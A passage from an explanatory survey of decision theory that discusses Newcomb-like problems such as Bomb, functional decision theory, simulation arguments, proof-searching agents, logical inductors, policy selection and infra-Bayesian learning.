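MacAskill says that the Predictor simulated the agent, but not whether the simulated agent also saw a bomb and a note. One commenter argues that FDT's advice depends on this. There are at least three possibilities:

| What the Predictor forecast | What an agent following FDT does if she reads that it forecast Right |
|---|---|
| What she would take if she saw no bomb and no note | Takes Right |
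| What she would take on reading this note | Takes Left |
| What she will actually take after reading a true note | Depends on how the Predictor treats people who do what the note says |

If the simulated agent saw no bomb, the agent's best policy is to take Left when she sees no bomb and Right when she sees one. The simulation takes Left, so there will almost certainly be no bomb. If she finds one anyway, the Predictor has made one of its extremely rare mistakes. Taking Right then saves her life, and her willingness to take it is not why the bomb is there. In this case FDT recommends Right, as MacAskill does.

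If the simulated agent read the same note, her response to it determines whether the Predictor plants the bomb, and FDT recommends Left. Critics can specify this version, so pointing out the ambiguity doesn't answer their objection to FDT. But people who argue about Bomb may have different problems in mind.

The third possibility raises the same difficulties as requiring a Predictor to forecast what someone with transparent boxes will actually do. If the agent takes Left whichever note she reads, only the note "Left" would be true, and she pays nothing. If she does whatever the note says, either note would be true, and the Predictor's choice between them decides whether she pays $100. If she does the opposite of what the note says, neither would be true.

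A commenter on the forum post *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) points out that the agent has eight policies rather than two, because she might find no note, a note that says "Left" or a note that says "Right". Under some of these policies, she does the opposite of whatever a note says, so the Predictor is wrong whenever it leaves her a true note. To make at most one mistake in 10²⁴ forecasts even about people with these policies, it can hardly ever leave them a true note. The commenter concludes that the best policy is usually to take Left if there is no note and Right if a note says that there is a bomb. This argument assumes that the error rate has to hold for every possible policy, and MacAskill could reply that the Predictor only needs to be that reliable about the people it meets.

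### Keeping a commitment

Another proposal is that the agent should take Left to keep a commitment, rather than because it is the rational choice at that moment. Followers of CDT, EDT and FDT can all agree that if she could have bound herself, before the Predictor examined her, to take Left, it would have been worth paying almost $100 to do so. She could therefore make one general commitment, to do whatever it would have been good to bind herself to do. People do something similar when they resolve at night to get up early, and then get up although they would rather stay in bed.

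The agent would then act as FDT recommends without having to believe that she can affect the past or that her procedure might give an output it doesn't give. The proposal also explains why FDT's defenders find Guaranteed Payoffs too strict. As one of MacAskill's commenters notes, someone who always followed that principle couldn't make a credible promise to anyone who understood her.

But the agent in Bomb may never have made such a commitment. In the same discussion, a commenter imagines her saying that since she is not bound, and cares only about herself, it is rational to take Right. Even if she had made one, she could break it by reaching for the other box. Drescher describes a commitment that would be easier to keep. Before an agent sees the transparent boxes, she gives $1,001 to someone who returns it only if she takes one box. Taking both boxes then leaves her $1 worse off than taking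 one, whether or not she finds the million. The agent in Bomb has no such arrangement to keep her from changing her mind.

Knowing which commitments are good is also hard. Schwarz argues against binding oneself to take one box, using a case called Newcomb's Revenge, in which the demon rewards people who would take both boxes in the ordinary problem. Suppose an agent is equally likely to face the ordinary problem or Newcomb's Revenge. She will take both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge whatever she commits to do in the ordinary problem.

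| Her commitment for the ordinary problem | Wins in the ordinary problem | Wins in Newcomb's Revenge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $500,500 |
| Both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $501,000 |

She does slightly better by committing to take both boxes. Committing to one-boxing is better only if she thinks the ordinary problem is a little more likely than the other. So even if she is committed in general to doing whatever it would have been good to bind herself to do, she can't work out what that is without an opinion about which Predictors she is likely to meet.

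### Whether you are the simulation

Another argument is that the agent knows less about her situation than she thinks. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives an early version in the blog post *Dude, it's like you read my mind*. Someone facing Newcomb's problem could base her choice on anything in her mind. For example, she might count the letters in some words connected with a childhood summer camp and take one box if the total is odd. To forecast this choice reliably, a Predictor would have to be able to forecast everything else about her. Aaronson calls this task "you-complete" and concludes that the Predictor must be running a copy of her. The copy has the same thoughts as she does, so she can't tell whether she is the copy.

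Neal shows that even a follower of CDT should then take one box. If she is the real participant, taking one box rather than two costs her $1,000. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the Predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box. If she thinks the two are equally likely, the difference in expected utility is

EU(one-boxing) − EU(two-boxing) = 0.5 × (−1,000) + 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 499,500

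She takes one box for an ordinary causal reason, and the Predictor's accuracy doesn't appear in the calculation. One-boxing is better whenever the probability that she is the simulation is above 1 in 1,001, so she doesn't need to think it is very likely. Drescher applies the argument to transparent boxes. If the Predictor simulates the agent once with a full box and once with an empty one, Drescher puts the probability that she is in a simulation at two-thirds. Seeing what is in the box rules out one of the two simulations, but the probability is still at least one half.

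*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* uses the same idea to defend taking Left in Bomb. MacAskill says the agent takes Left knowing that she will burn. But if the simulated agent also saw the bomb and the note, the real agent can't know that she is real. If she is the simulation, taking Left kills nobody and leaves the real Left box empty.

The post compares this with a coin toss that decides which of two identical rooms you wake up in. You can take a box that gives you $10,000 if the coin landed heads and costs you $100 if it landed tails. Since you can't tell which room you are in, you should take the box, which is worth $4,950 on average. The post argues that it makes no sense to ask what you should do if the coin landed tails, because you can't know that it did.

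But in Bomb, the argument could lead a follower of CDT to either choice, because the probability that she is real depends on what she expects to do. Suppose there is one simulation, and it sees the same things as someone who has found the bomb. If she is disposed to take Left, the simulation always sees the bomb, but the real agent sees it only once in 10²⁴ cases. When she sees it, she should therefore be almost certain that she is the simulation, so she takes Left. If she is disposed to take Right, both of them see the bomb, and she has an even chance of being real. Taking Left would then give her a 50% chance of burning to death and a 50% chance of saving the real agent $100, so she takes Right.

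Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, study this approach for Newcomb-like problems generally. They look for reasonable beliefs about where one is, such as that one might be in a simulation, that would lead a follower of CDT to the policy that looks best in advance. In some of their models the world simulates the agent, but they also have an approach that doesn't use such models. They prove that under certain conditions the policy that looks best in advance is among those CDT recommends. CDT can recommend other policies too, as the two stable answers in Bomb show.

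### When randomising pays

Aaronson argues that an agent can't escape Newcomb's problem by tossing a coin. Suppose she takes one box with probability p, and the Predictor forecasts this and fills the box with the same probability. On average she gets 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p), which is highest when she always takes one box.

Neal finds a case where randomising does pay. The Predictor can't copy the participant perfectly, so it runs three simulations and goes with the majority. Each simulated participant randomises independently with the same probability p as the real one. The probability that at least two of the three take one box is

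q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

and the real participant's average winnings are

1,000,000q + 1,000(1 − p)

The real participant's average winnings are highest when p is about 0.99983. She then sometimes takes both boxes and gets the extra $1,000, and if only one simulation does the same, the other two outvote it. Her winnings average about $1,000,000.08, which is eight cents more than if she always took one box.

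The participant reaches the same figure by her own reasoning. There are three simulations and one real person, so the probability that she is real is one in four. If she is a simulation, her choice matters only when the other two disagree, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). She has no reason to prefer either act when

¼ × 1,000 = ¾ × 2p(1 − p) × 1,000,000

and the relevant solution is again about 0.99983. Eight cents is not much, but it makes a point about how the copies are related. Some arguments for one-boxing treat the real and simulated participants as one person who must always make the same choice. If that were right, she could gain nothing by randomising. In Neal's example she gains because the copies follow the same policy but sometimes act differently.

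### Predictors that simulate nobody

These arguments work only if the Predictor creates someone whose position the agent could mistake for her own. A reader of Aaronson's post doubted that the Predictor would have to do this, since it has to forecast only one choice and might need to model only a small part of the agent's brain. The reader added that if Aaronson's argument became famous, the Predictor could check whether the agent knew and accepted it. Aaronson replied that he was defining a complete copy of her as anything that can predict her behaviour. But a definition can't show that such a thing has experiences like hers. And people rarely make important choices by counting letters, so a Predictor could often be right without being able to follow their every thought.

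Neal's own Predictor doesn't simulate anyone, but he assumes that a simulation detailed enough for near-perfect accuracy would be conscious. Someone who thinks the simulation would behave like her without experiencing anything can be sure that she isn't the simulation. In that case, Neal says, she should treat the Predictor like one that uses categories and take both boxes.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, objects that we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, and that a self-interested agent who turns out to be the simulation has no reason to care how much money the real person gets. Neal admits that a simulated participant who didn't care about the real one should choose as if she were real, which means taking both boxes under CDT. But he finds such indifference bizarre in someone who thinks almost exactly as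 the real participant does and is never sure that she isn't that person. He also doubts that it is coherent, since people change from minute to minute and still care about their future selves.

Neal may be right about what most people would care about, but stipulating that the simulation isn't conscious blocks the argument. A commenter on the 2025 forum post suggests an even simpler change to Bomb, in which the Predictor deduces the agent's choice by analysing her brain. FDT still seems to recommend Left, but she no longer has any particular reason to think she is a simulation. So the simulation argument can't justify FDT's advice in general. It gives her a reason to take Left only in some versions of the case, and in those versions a follower of CDT may have the same reason.

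### Removing the ambiguities

What FDT recommends in a case like Bomb depends on what the Predictor does in response to each forecast and what observation the forecast is about. People who disagree about FDT can agree on these facts about the Predictor. Another case from Bentham's Bulldog specifies both. A Predictor puts everyone into a deep sleep. It wakes you only if it forecasts that, thirty years after waking, you will painfully cut off your own leg for no further benefit. Its forecasts are 99.9% accurate, and being awake is very valuable to you.

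You have now been awake for thirty years. Suppose that the Predictor made its forecast from a brain scan and simulated nobody, so you can't be a simulation. A policy of cutting off the leg raises your chance of waking from 0.1% to 99.9%, so FDT recommends cutting it off if you value being awake slightly more than keeping the leg and avoiding the pain. CDT and EDT recommend keeping the leg, because you are already awake.

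Bentham's Bulldog thinks FDT's advice is crazy. A defender of FDT can reply that almost everyone who would refuse is still asleep. Both sides agree about what the Predictor forecast and how it responded, so learning more about the Predictor would not settle their dispute. They disagree about whether to judge the act you are about to perform or the policy that led the Predictor to wake you.

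## What happens when the agent can work out the forecast itself

So far the agent has learned the forecast from an outside source, such as a card, a note or a transparent box. If she knows how the Predictor works and has more computing power than it does, she can go through its calculation herself and find out what it forecast.

Being able to calculate the forecast causes trouble even for a follower of functional decision theory (FDT), who chooses a policy without updating on what she sees. The result of a calculation is a mathematical fact rather than an observation, and she would normally use every mathematical fact she knows to work out what she would earn under each policy.

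### Agent simulates predictor

Gary Drescher described the problem, and Vladimir Slepnev gave a formal version in 2011. An index page, LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor*, lists later attempts to solve it. The Predictor can't simulate the agent in detail, so it relies on a general understanding of how she reasons and how much computing power she has. She can simulate the Predictor completely. Then:

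1. The agent runs the simulation and learns the forecast.
2. Because she has derived the forecast, she gives it a probability of 1 whichever act she considers. Two-boxing therefore looks $1,000 better.
3. The Predictor understands that she reasons this way. It forecasts two-boxing and leaves the opaque box empty.
4. Her simulation correctly shows a forecast of two-boxing, and she leaves with $1,000.

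An agent too slow to run the simulation could still treat the forecast as depending on her choice. She would take one box and get $1,000,000, so the first agent ends up $999,000 poorer because she has more computing power.

Wei Dai noticed the same difficulty in his own updateless decision theory. He imagined two agents who reason in similar but not identical ways and play a Prisoner's Dilemma in turn. An updateless second player can see the first player's move and still treat the two choices as correlated. But if she can calculate that move, she is no longer uncertain about it, and Dai pointed out that without uncertainty there is no correlation. She therefore defects, and the first player, expecting this, defects too.

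Vladimir Nesov, another contributor to these theories, suggested that the first player's move might be a function of the second player's, so that the simulation would give no definite answer. Dai replied that a player with more computing power can keep simulating until the other runs out of time and has to move. He traced the problem to the part of his theory that works out what would follow from each choice. If that part is designed to be as accurate as possible, it will simulate the other player whenever it can. But an agent can't refuse to simulate anyone, because in some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, she should simulate her opponent if she can.

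*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) discusses a game of Slepnev's in which better prediction also hurts the predictor. A human and a program each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise, both get nothing. The human has heard that the program is a very good predictor and writes 9. The program simulates the human, sees the 9 and writes 1. The human wins $9 to $1 because the program can predict the human in more detail than the human can predict the program.

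### Agents that search for proofs

Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this problem by assuming that an FDT agent already has a correct graph, with an arrow from her decision procedure to the forecast. If she has to discover that arrow by reasoning, she needs a method that finds it even when she could also calculate the forecast. Researchers looking for such a method have studied agents that are computer programs and reason by formal proof, because it is possible to prove what these agents will do.

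The version that Soares and Fallenstein describe uses Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. The program has a complete description of its environment, including any copies or models of itself. It goes through the possible payoffs from best to worst, and for each payoff *u* it searches for a PA proof of a statement of the form "if this program outputs act *a*, the payoff is *u*". It performs the first act for which it finds such a proof.

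If the Predictor in Newcomb's problem runs an exact copy of the program, the program first searches for an act that provably pays $1,001,000. There is none, because the copy always makes the same choice. The program then searches for an act that provably pays $1,000,000, finds a proof for one-boxing and takes one box. It doesn't need to be given the copy's location, because the proof accounts for the copy automatically.

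No real program could do this, because checking that no proof exists can take an infinite search. Soares and Fallenstein accept this, because they want a definition of the best choice rather than a practical method. A more serious problem is that these "if" statements follow ordinary logic, where such a statement is true whenever its first half is false. If the program in fact takes both boxes, then "if it takes one box, it gets $1,000,000" and "if it takes one box, it gets nothing" are both true.

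A program that compares the payoffs in the first proofs it finds could choose badly. It might prove that one-boxing pays nothing and that two-boxing pays $1,000, and so take both boxes. The statement "if I one-box, I get nothing" would then be true simply because the program doesn't one-box, so the proof would contain no error. Researchers call such proofs *spurious*. More generally, once a program can prove that it won't one-box, it can prove anything about what would happen if it did.

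*Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) shows how easily this happens when the method judges another agent's options. Suppose a program always outputs "Low", and the options High, Medium and Low really pay 3, 2 and 1. PA proves that the program doesn't output "Medium", so it also proves that if the program output "Medium", the payoff would be 3. If the method considers Medium before High, it recommends Medium.

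The method does better when it judges its own options, because it checks the best payoff first. If PA could prove that the program doesn't perform some act, PA would also prove that this act leads to the best payoff. The program would then have to perform either that act, contradicting the proof, or another act that provably leads to the best payoff. So either the program gets the best payoff, or PA can't rule out any of its acts and the proofs the program finds are genuine. This works for a program examining itself, but it doesn't explain what it means to say that the "Low" program could have output "High".

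### A stronger or weaker system

In 2014 a mathematician writing as orthonormal on the Alignment Forum proved two results about such agents and a Predictor that also searches for proofs. Either the agent or the Predictor reasons in PA, and the other reasons in ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory. ZFC is stronger than PA and proves that PA is sound, meaning that everything PA proves about the whole numbers is true, but PA can't prove that ZFC is sound in this sense.

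| | Agent searches | Predictor searches | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| First result | ZFC proofs up to length N | All PA proofs | One box, $1,000,000 |
| Second result | All PA proofs | ZFC proofs up to length N | Both boxes, $1,000 |

Both results rely on a lemma about any program that returns 1 or 2. Suppose ZFC has a proof of length about log N that the program finishes within N steps. Then ZFC also has a proof of about the same length that *the program returns 1 if and only if PA proves that it returns 1*.

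One half of the lemma follows from the soundness of PA, since if PA proves that the program returns 1, then the program does return 1. For the other half, suppose the program returns 1. It does so after finitely many steps, and listing every step gives a PA proof that it returns 1. The ZFC proof stays short because it shows only that such a PA proof exists, without writing it out.

In the first result, the Predictor fills the box if it finds a PA proof that the agent takes one box. By the lemma, the agent can prove in ZFC that its taking one box is equivalent to PA proving that it does, and therefore to the box being full. So it can prove that one-boxing pays $1,000,000.

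The agent must also not find a proof of a higher payoff first. If it proved that two-boxing pays $1,001,000, it would take both boxes, the Predictor would leave the opaque box empty, and the agent would get only $1,000. ZFC would then have proved a false statement that it can also refute, which is impossible if ZFC is consistent. Similar arguments rule out the other misleading proofs, so the agent takes one box. Because the agent finishes in a finite time, PA proves that it took one box, and the Predictor fills the opaque box.

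In the second result, the agent has unlimited time but weaker axioms. The Predictor's search is finite, so the agent can reproduce it in PA and prove what the Predictor forecast. If the forecast is one-boxing, PA proves that two-boxing pays $1,001,000, and the agent takes both boxes. If the forecast is two-boxing, PA proves that two-boxing pays $1,000 and doesn't prove that either act pays more, so the agent again takes both. This argument is short enough for the Predictor to find in ZFC, so the Predictor forecasts two-boxing and leaves the box empty.

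The second agent's ability to simulate the Predictor is only part of why it fails. It also can't prove that the Predictor's axioms are consistent, so it has no proof that the Predictor's forecasts are reliable. One commenter suggested that two-boxing might therefore be correct for this agent, just as it would be for someone who saw no reason to trust a fortune teller. But the commenter was worried that the agent proves "if I take one box, I get nothing" but not "if I take one box, I get $1,000,000". If the agent had no opinion about the Predictor, we would expect it to prove neither.

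### Contradicting one's own proofs

In 2012, Nesov proposed a way to avoid spurious proofs. Before choosing, the agent searches, up to some limit, for proofs about what it will do. If it finds one, it does the opposite. For example, if it proves that it won't take one box, it takes one box.

With this *diagonal step*, the agent resembles the contrary agent for whom no published forecast can be right, but it never has to do the opposite of what it has proved. If its axioms are sound, no proof within the limit shows that it won't take one box, because the agent would respond by taking one and make the conclusion false. This makes the agent's choice too complicated for its own proofs to settle before it decides.

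The agent can still prove conditional statements such as "if I take one box, the Predictor forecasts one box". Nesov stresses this because agents need such statements to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If each player were completely unpredictable, neither could prove that cooperating would lead the other to cooperate.

The diagonal step also rules out spurious conditionals. Suppose the genuine proof that one-boxing pays $1,000,000 has length L, and the agent finds an equally short proof that one-boxing pays nothing. Since the payoff can't be both, the two proofs together prove that the agent doesn't take one box. This combined proof is slightly longer than 2L. If the agent sets its limit high enough to include the combined proof, the diagonal step applies and the agent takes one box, contradicting what it proved. That is impossible if its axioms are sound, so the agent can't find the spurious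 proof.

The agent therefore needs to know in advance roughly how long the genuine proof is. Otherwise it needs an oracle, an imaginary device that instantly determines whether a statement has a proof.

Nesov also tried to apply the method when the agent can simulate a weaker Predictor. Suppose the Predictor fills the box only if it can prove that the agent takes one box. The agent adds a rule that if it discovers early on that the Predictor forecast one-boxing, it takes both boxes. A sound Predictor can't prove that the agent takes one box if it actually takes both, so the agent never makes this discovery early on. The agent therefore still doesn't know the forecast while it considers what its choice would imply, which may also make it simple enough for the Predictor to understand. Nesov presented this as a possible repair, and it works only with this kind of Predictor.

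An agent that wants a slower Predictor to predict one-boxing must also decide in time. In another problem of Slepnev's, the Predictor simulates the agent for N steps and assumes two-boxing if it hasn't finished. Even a large N may not give the agent enough time. If N has no description shorter than its own digits, any proof about the problem must use about log₂ N bits to specify N. Trying every proof of that length takes more than N steps, so the agent finds the proof that favours one-boxing only after the simulation has ended. If N is huge but has a short description, such as a tower of exponents, Slepnev's agent can find the proof and take one box in time.

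### Choosing a policy before thinking further

Abram Demski's remedy, in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), is for the agent to choose how it will act before it works out the forecast. The proposal uses a logical inductor, a 2016 algorithm that gives probabilities to mathematical statements nobody has yet proved or refuted. It works like a market in which simple programs bet on such statements. The prices serve as probabilities and improve as the market runs.

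The agent runs the inductor for a short time and uses its early probabilities to choose a policy. The policy is a rule for using the better probabilities the agent will have later. The agent then runs the inductor for longer and follows the policy, even if it learns exactly what the Predictor forecast.

At the early stage the agent doesn't know the forecast, so it can still see that a policy of one-boxing goes with a forecast of one-boxing. A slower Predictor can reproduce this short calculation, even though it couldn't follow all the agent's later reasoning. The agent therefore does best to choose a policy of predictably one-boxing.

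The best policy depends on what the Predictor does with its forecast. If the Predictor fills the box whenever it is at least 95% confident that the agent will take one box, the agent can do so just over 95% of the time and earn nearly $50 extra on average. If the Predictor puts in an amount proportional to its confidence, the agent should always take one box. By the same method, the agent refuses to pay in XOR blackmail, because it can see at the early stage that paying wouldn't make termites less likely.

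Demski calls the method a "dirty trick" because it doesn't say how early the agent should choose. Suppose a Predictor asks an agent for $100 if a certain distant digit of pi is odd. If the digit is even, the Predictor pays $10,000 to any agent it forecasts would have paid the $100. An agent that chooses before it can calculate the digit, and considers odd and even equally likely, should adopt a policy of paying, which is worth $4,950 on average. An agent that chooses too late already knows the digit and refuses to pay. The easier the digit is to calculate, the earlier the agent must choose. But if it chooses earlier, its other mathematical beliefs are also worse, and it may take seriously possibilities it would soon have ruled out.

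Choosing early doesn't help in every problem. In Troll Bridge, an agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses only as an experiment. Learning agents occasionally try acts they don't favour, to find out what happens. If the agent had a proof that crossing leads to an explosion, it would cross only as an experiment, and the troll would blow up the bridge. So if there is such a proof, its conclusion is true. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can also prove the statement. The agent therefore proves that crossing leads to an explosion and doesn't cross, although the troll would have let it cross if it wasn't experimenting. Demski thinks policy selection fails here however slowly the early stage grows, but says he has not checked the argument in detail.

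The early stage picks the policy that the agent follows later, and the agent can't reconsider it after thinking longer unless the policy allows this. Demski would prefer an agent that could keep improving its choice of policy without undermining the reasons for choosing early.

### Stages of reasoning as a kind of time

Demski's *Logical Time* describes the same idea more generally. A chess player considers moving her bishop, imagines the moves that would follow, sees that she would lose and decides not to move it. Her actual game depends on the imagined one, even though the imagined one never takes place. Demski says that her decision comes later in *logical time* than the imagined game. Similarly, anyone who works out what another agent will do places herself later than that agent's choice. In Slepnev's number game, the program comes later than the human, and it loses because the human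 has already settled on 9.

Going first is also risky, because both players may try it. If both players in the number game decide early to write 9, the total is 18 and neither gets anything. An agent that always chooses before it works out what others will do can end up in this kind of race to commit first.

The second of the 2014 results shows that logical time can have two dimensions. The agent can search longer proofs than the Predictor, so it is later in one dimension, but the Predictor has stronger axioms, so it is later in the other. Each can then work out what the other will do. The agent sees only that the Predictor finishes its search early, so it concludes that it can't affect the forecast. Demski notes that a logical inductor mostly merges the two dimensions, because with enough time it learns to predict what stronger axioms would prove. A Predictor that stops early can then still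 forecast the agent well, but always with some chance of error.

Demski also suggests that an agent can treat a single game as one in a series, by examining simpler versions in which both players have had less time to think and responding to what happened there. Two such agents could cooperate in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma by playing tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the other player's previous move. But by the folk theorem, a standard result about repeated games, almost any pattern of play can be stable when a game repeats, including nearly constant defection. Cooperation is therefore possible, but treating the game as a series doesn't show how agents would reach it. The players might also disagree about which simpler games count as earlier. Demski offers logical time as an informal aid to intuition and asks readers not to take it too seriously.

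### Where the problem of counterpossibles stands

All these proposals are meant to let an agent consider what would follow if it did something it won't do. Schwarz objected that FDT has no rule for evaluating such counterpossibles, and the technical work has not yet produced a general one.

In their 2015 paper, Soares and Fallenstein examined two approaches: the proof search, and a graph like those causal theorists use, with an extra node for each algorithm. To build the graph, an agent would have to recognise its own algorithm in someone else's program, even if that program were in another language. This is harder if the other program copies the agent 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise, or if it uses only a rough model of how similar agents behave. Nobody had a rule for how changing the output of one algorithm should affect the others, and Soares and Fallenstein were not sure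 that the question had a meaningful general answer.

They hoped that a theory of reasoning under *logical uncertainty*, or uncertainty about what follows from what one already knows, would help. The logical inductor provided such a theory a year later, but it gives probabilities for what is true, not for what would be true if an algorithm gave a different output. *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals* (named after Scott Garrabrant, one of the inventors of the logical inductor) proposes a modified inductor that takes a possible act as an extra input and forms a separate set of beliefs for each act. Any scheme like this needs a fair way to score predictions about acts that the agent doesn't perform.

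Demski came to doubt that there is a single correct answer. Someone outside a decision problem can put different agents into it and compare the results. An agent inside the problem can't do this, but it can go back to an early stage of its own reasoning, when its choice was still open. Different stages would give different answers, and on this view none is uniquely correct.

Sjölander's 2026 model avoids counterpossibles by treating the agent's decision theory as an ordinary cause of the forecast. A Predictor that relies only on the agent's age, sex and education uses factors that may have influenced which theory she follows. If it also measures her eye movements, body language or brain activity, it may detect effects of the theory itself. But the model provides no method for supposing that the forecast was different once the agent has calculated it.

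### Learning from repeated forecasts

Another approach is to let the agent play Newcomb's problem many times and learn which choice earns more money. Vanessa Kosoy, who developed a theory of learning called infra-Bayesianism, has claimed that almost any reasonable learning algorithm will come to take one box this way. It learns that one-boxing is usually followed by a million dollars, and it can do so without an explanation of why.

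In 2021, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues proved a limit on this claim. If an agent learns an average value for each act and chooses the act with the highest value, it can settle only on a ratifiable policy, which in Newcomb's problem means two-boxing.

The two claims are compatible because they apply to different Predictors. Suppose an agent takes one box 99% of the time and, as an experiment, both boxes 1% of the time. If the Predictor foresees the act in each round, two-boxing pays only $1,000, and the agent learns to take one box. If the Predictor knows only the agent's policy, it fills the box equally often whether the agent takes one box or both. Two-boxing then pays $1,000 more on average, so the agent gradually learns to take both boxes, and the Predictor fills the box less and less often.

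Infra-Bayesianism is meant to handle both kinds of Predictor. An ordinary Bayesian agent gives a probability to each hypothesis about its environment, and its guarantees usually require one of those hypotheses to be true, which is a poor assumption if the environment contains a Predictor as complicated as the agent. An infra-Bayesian agent can leave some hypotheses without probabilities and choose the policy with the best worst-case average. When it learns something, it keeps track of the value of the possibilities it has ruled out, so its later choices agree with the policy that looked best in advance.

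Kosoy claims that in repeated problems such an agent's average winnings approach those of an FDT agent, as long as the problem meets a condition called *pseudocausality*. The transparent-box problem meets it if the Predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing an empty box. The usual version, in which the Predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing a full box, meets it only if there is some random noise. Kosoy has proposed variants of the theory with weaker conditions.

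In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) describe what they call the first working infra-Bayesian learning program. They illustrate its caution with two slot machines. The first pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown process picks new values every round. The agent always plays the second machine because its worst case is better. It would keep doing so even if the first had paid out more often so far.

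They also tested it on Newcomb's problem, with $1 in the transparent box and $10 or nothing in the opaque one. The agent takes one box with probability p. A Predictor of accuracy α reads this policy and forecasts one-boxing with probability

q = p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)

so the agent's average winnings are

10q + (1 − p)

These rise with p whenever α is above 0.55, and the program took one box above that accuracy and both boxes below it. With these prizes, EDT switches at the same accuracy. Aryal and colleagues argue that their agent one-boxes for the right reason and that EDT misrepresents the causal structure of the problem.

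This is weaker evidence for infra-Bayesianism than it may seem, because the program already had the payoffs, the Predictor's accuracy and the way forecasts depend on policies. Aryal and colleagues say it had nothing to learn. Its worst-case reasoning made no difference either, since it had only one hypothesis. Any agent that compared policies using these two formulas would have made the same choices. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether an agent can discover that a forecast depends on its policy, or whether it would still treat the forecast as dependent on its policy after calculating it.
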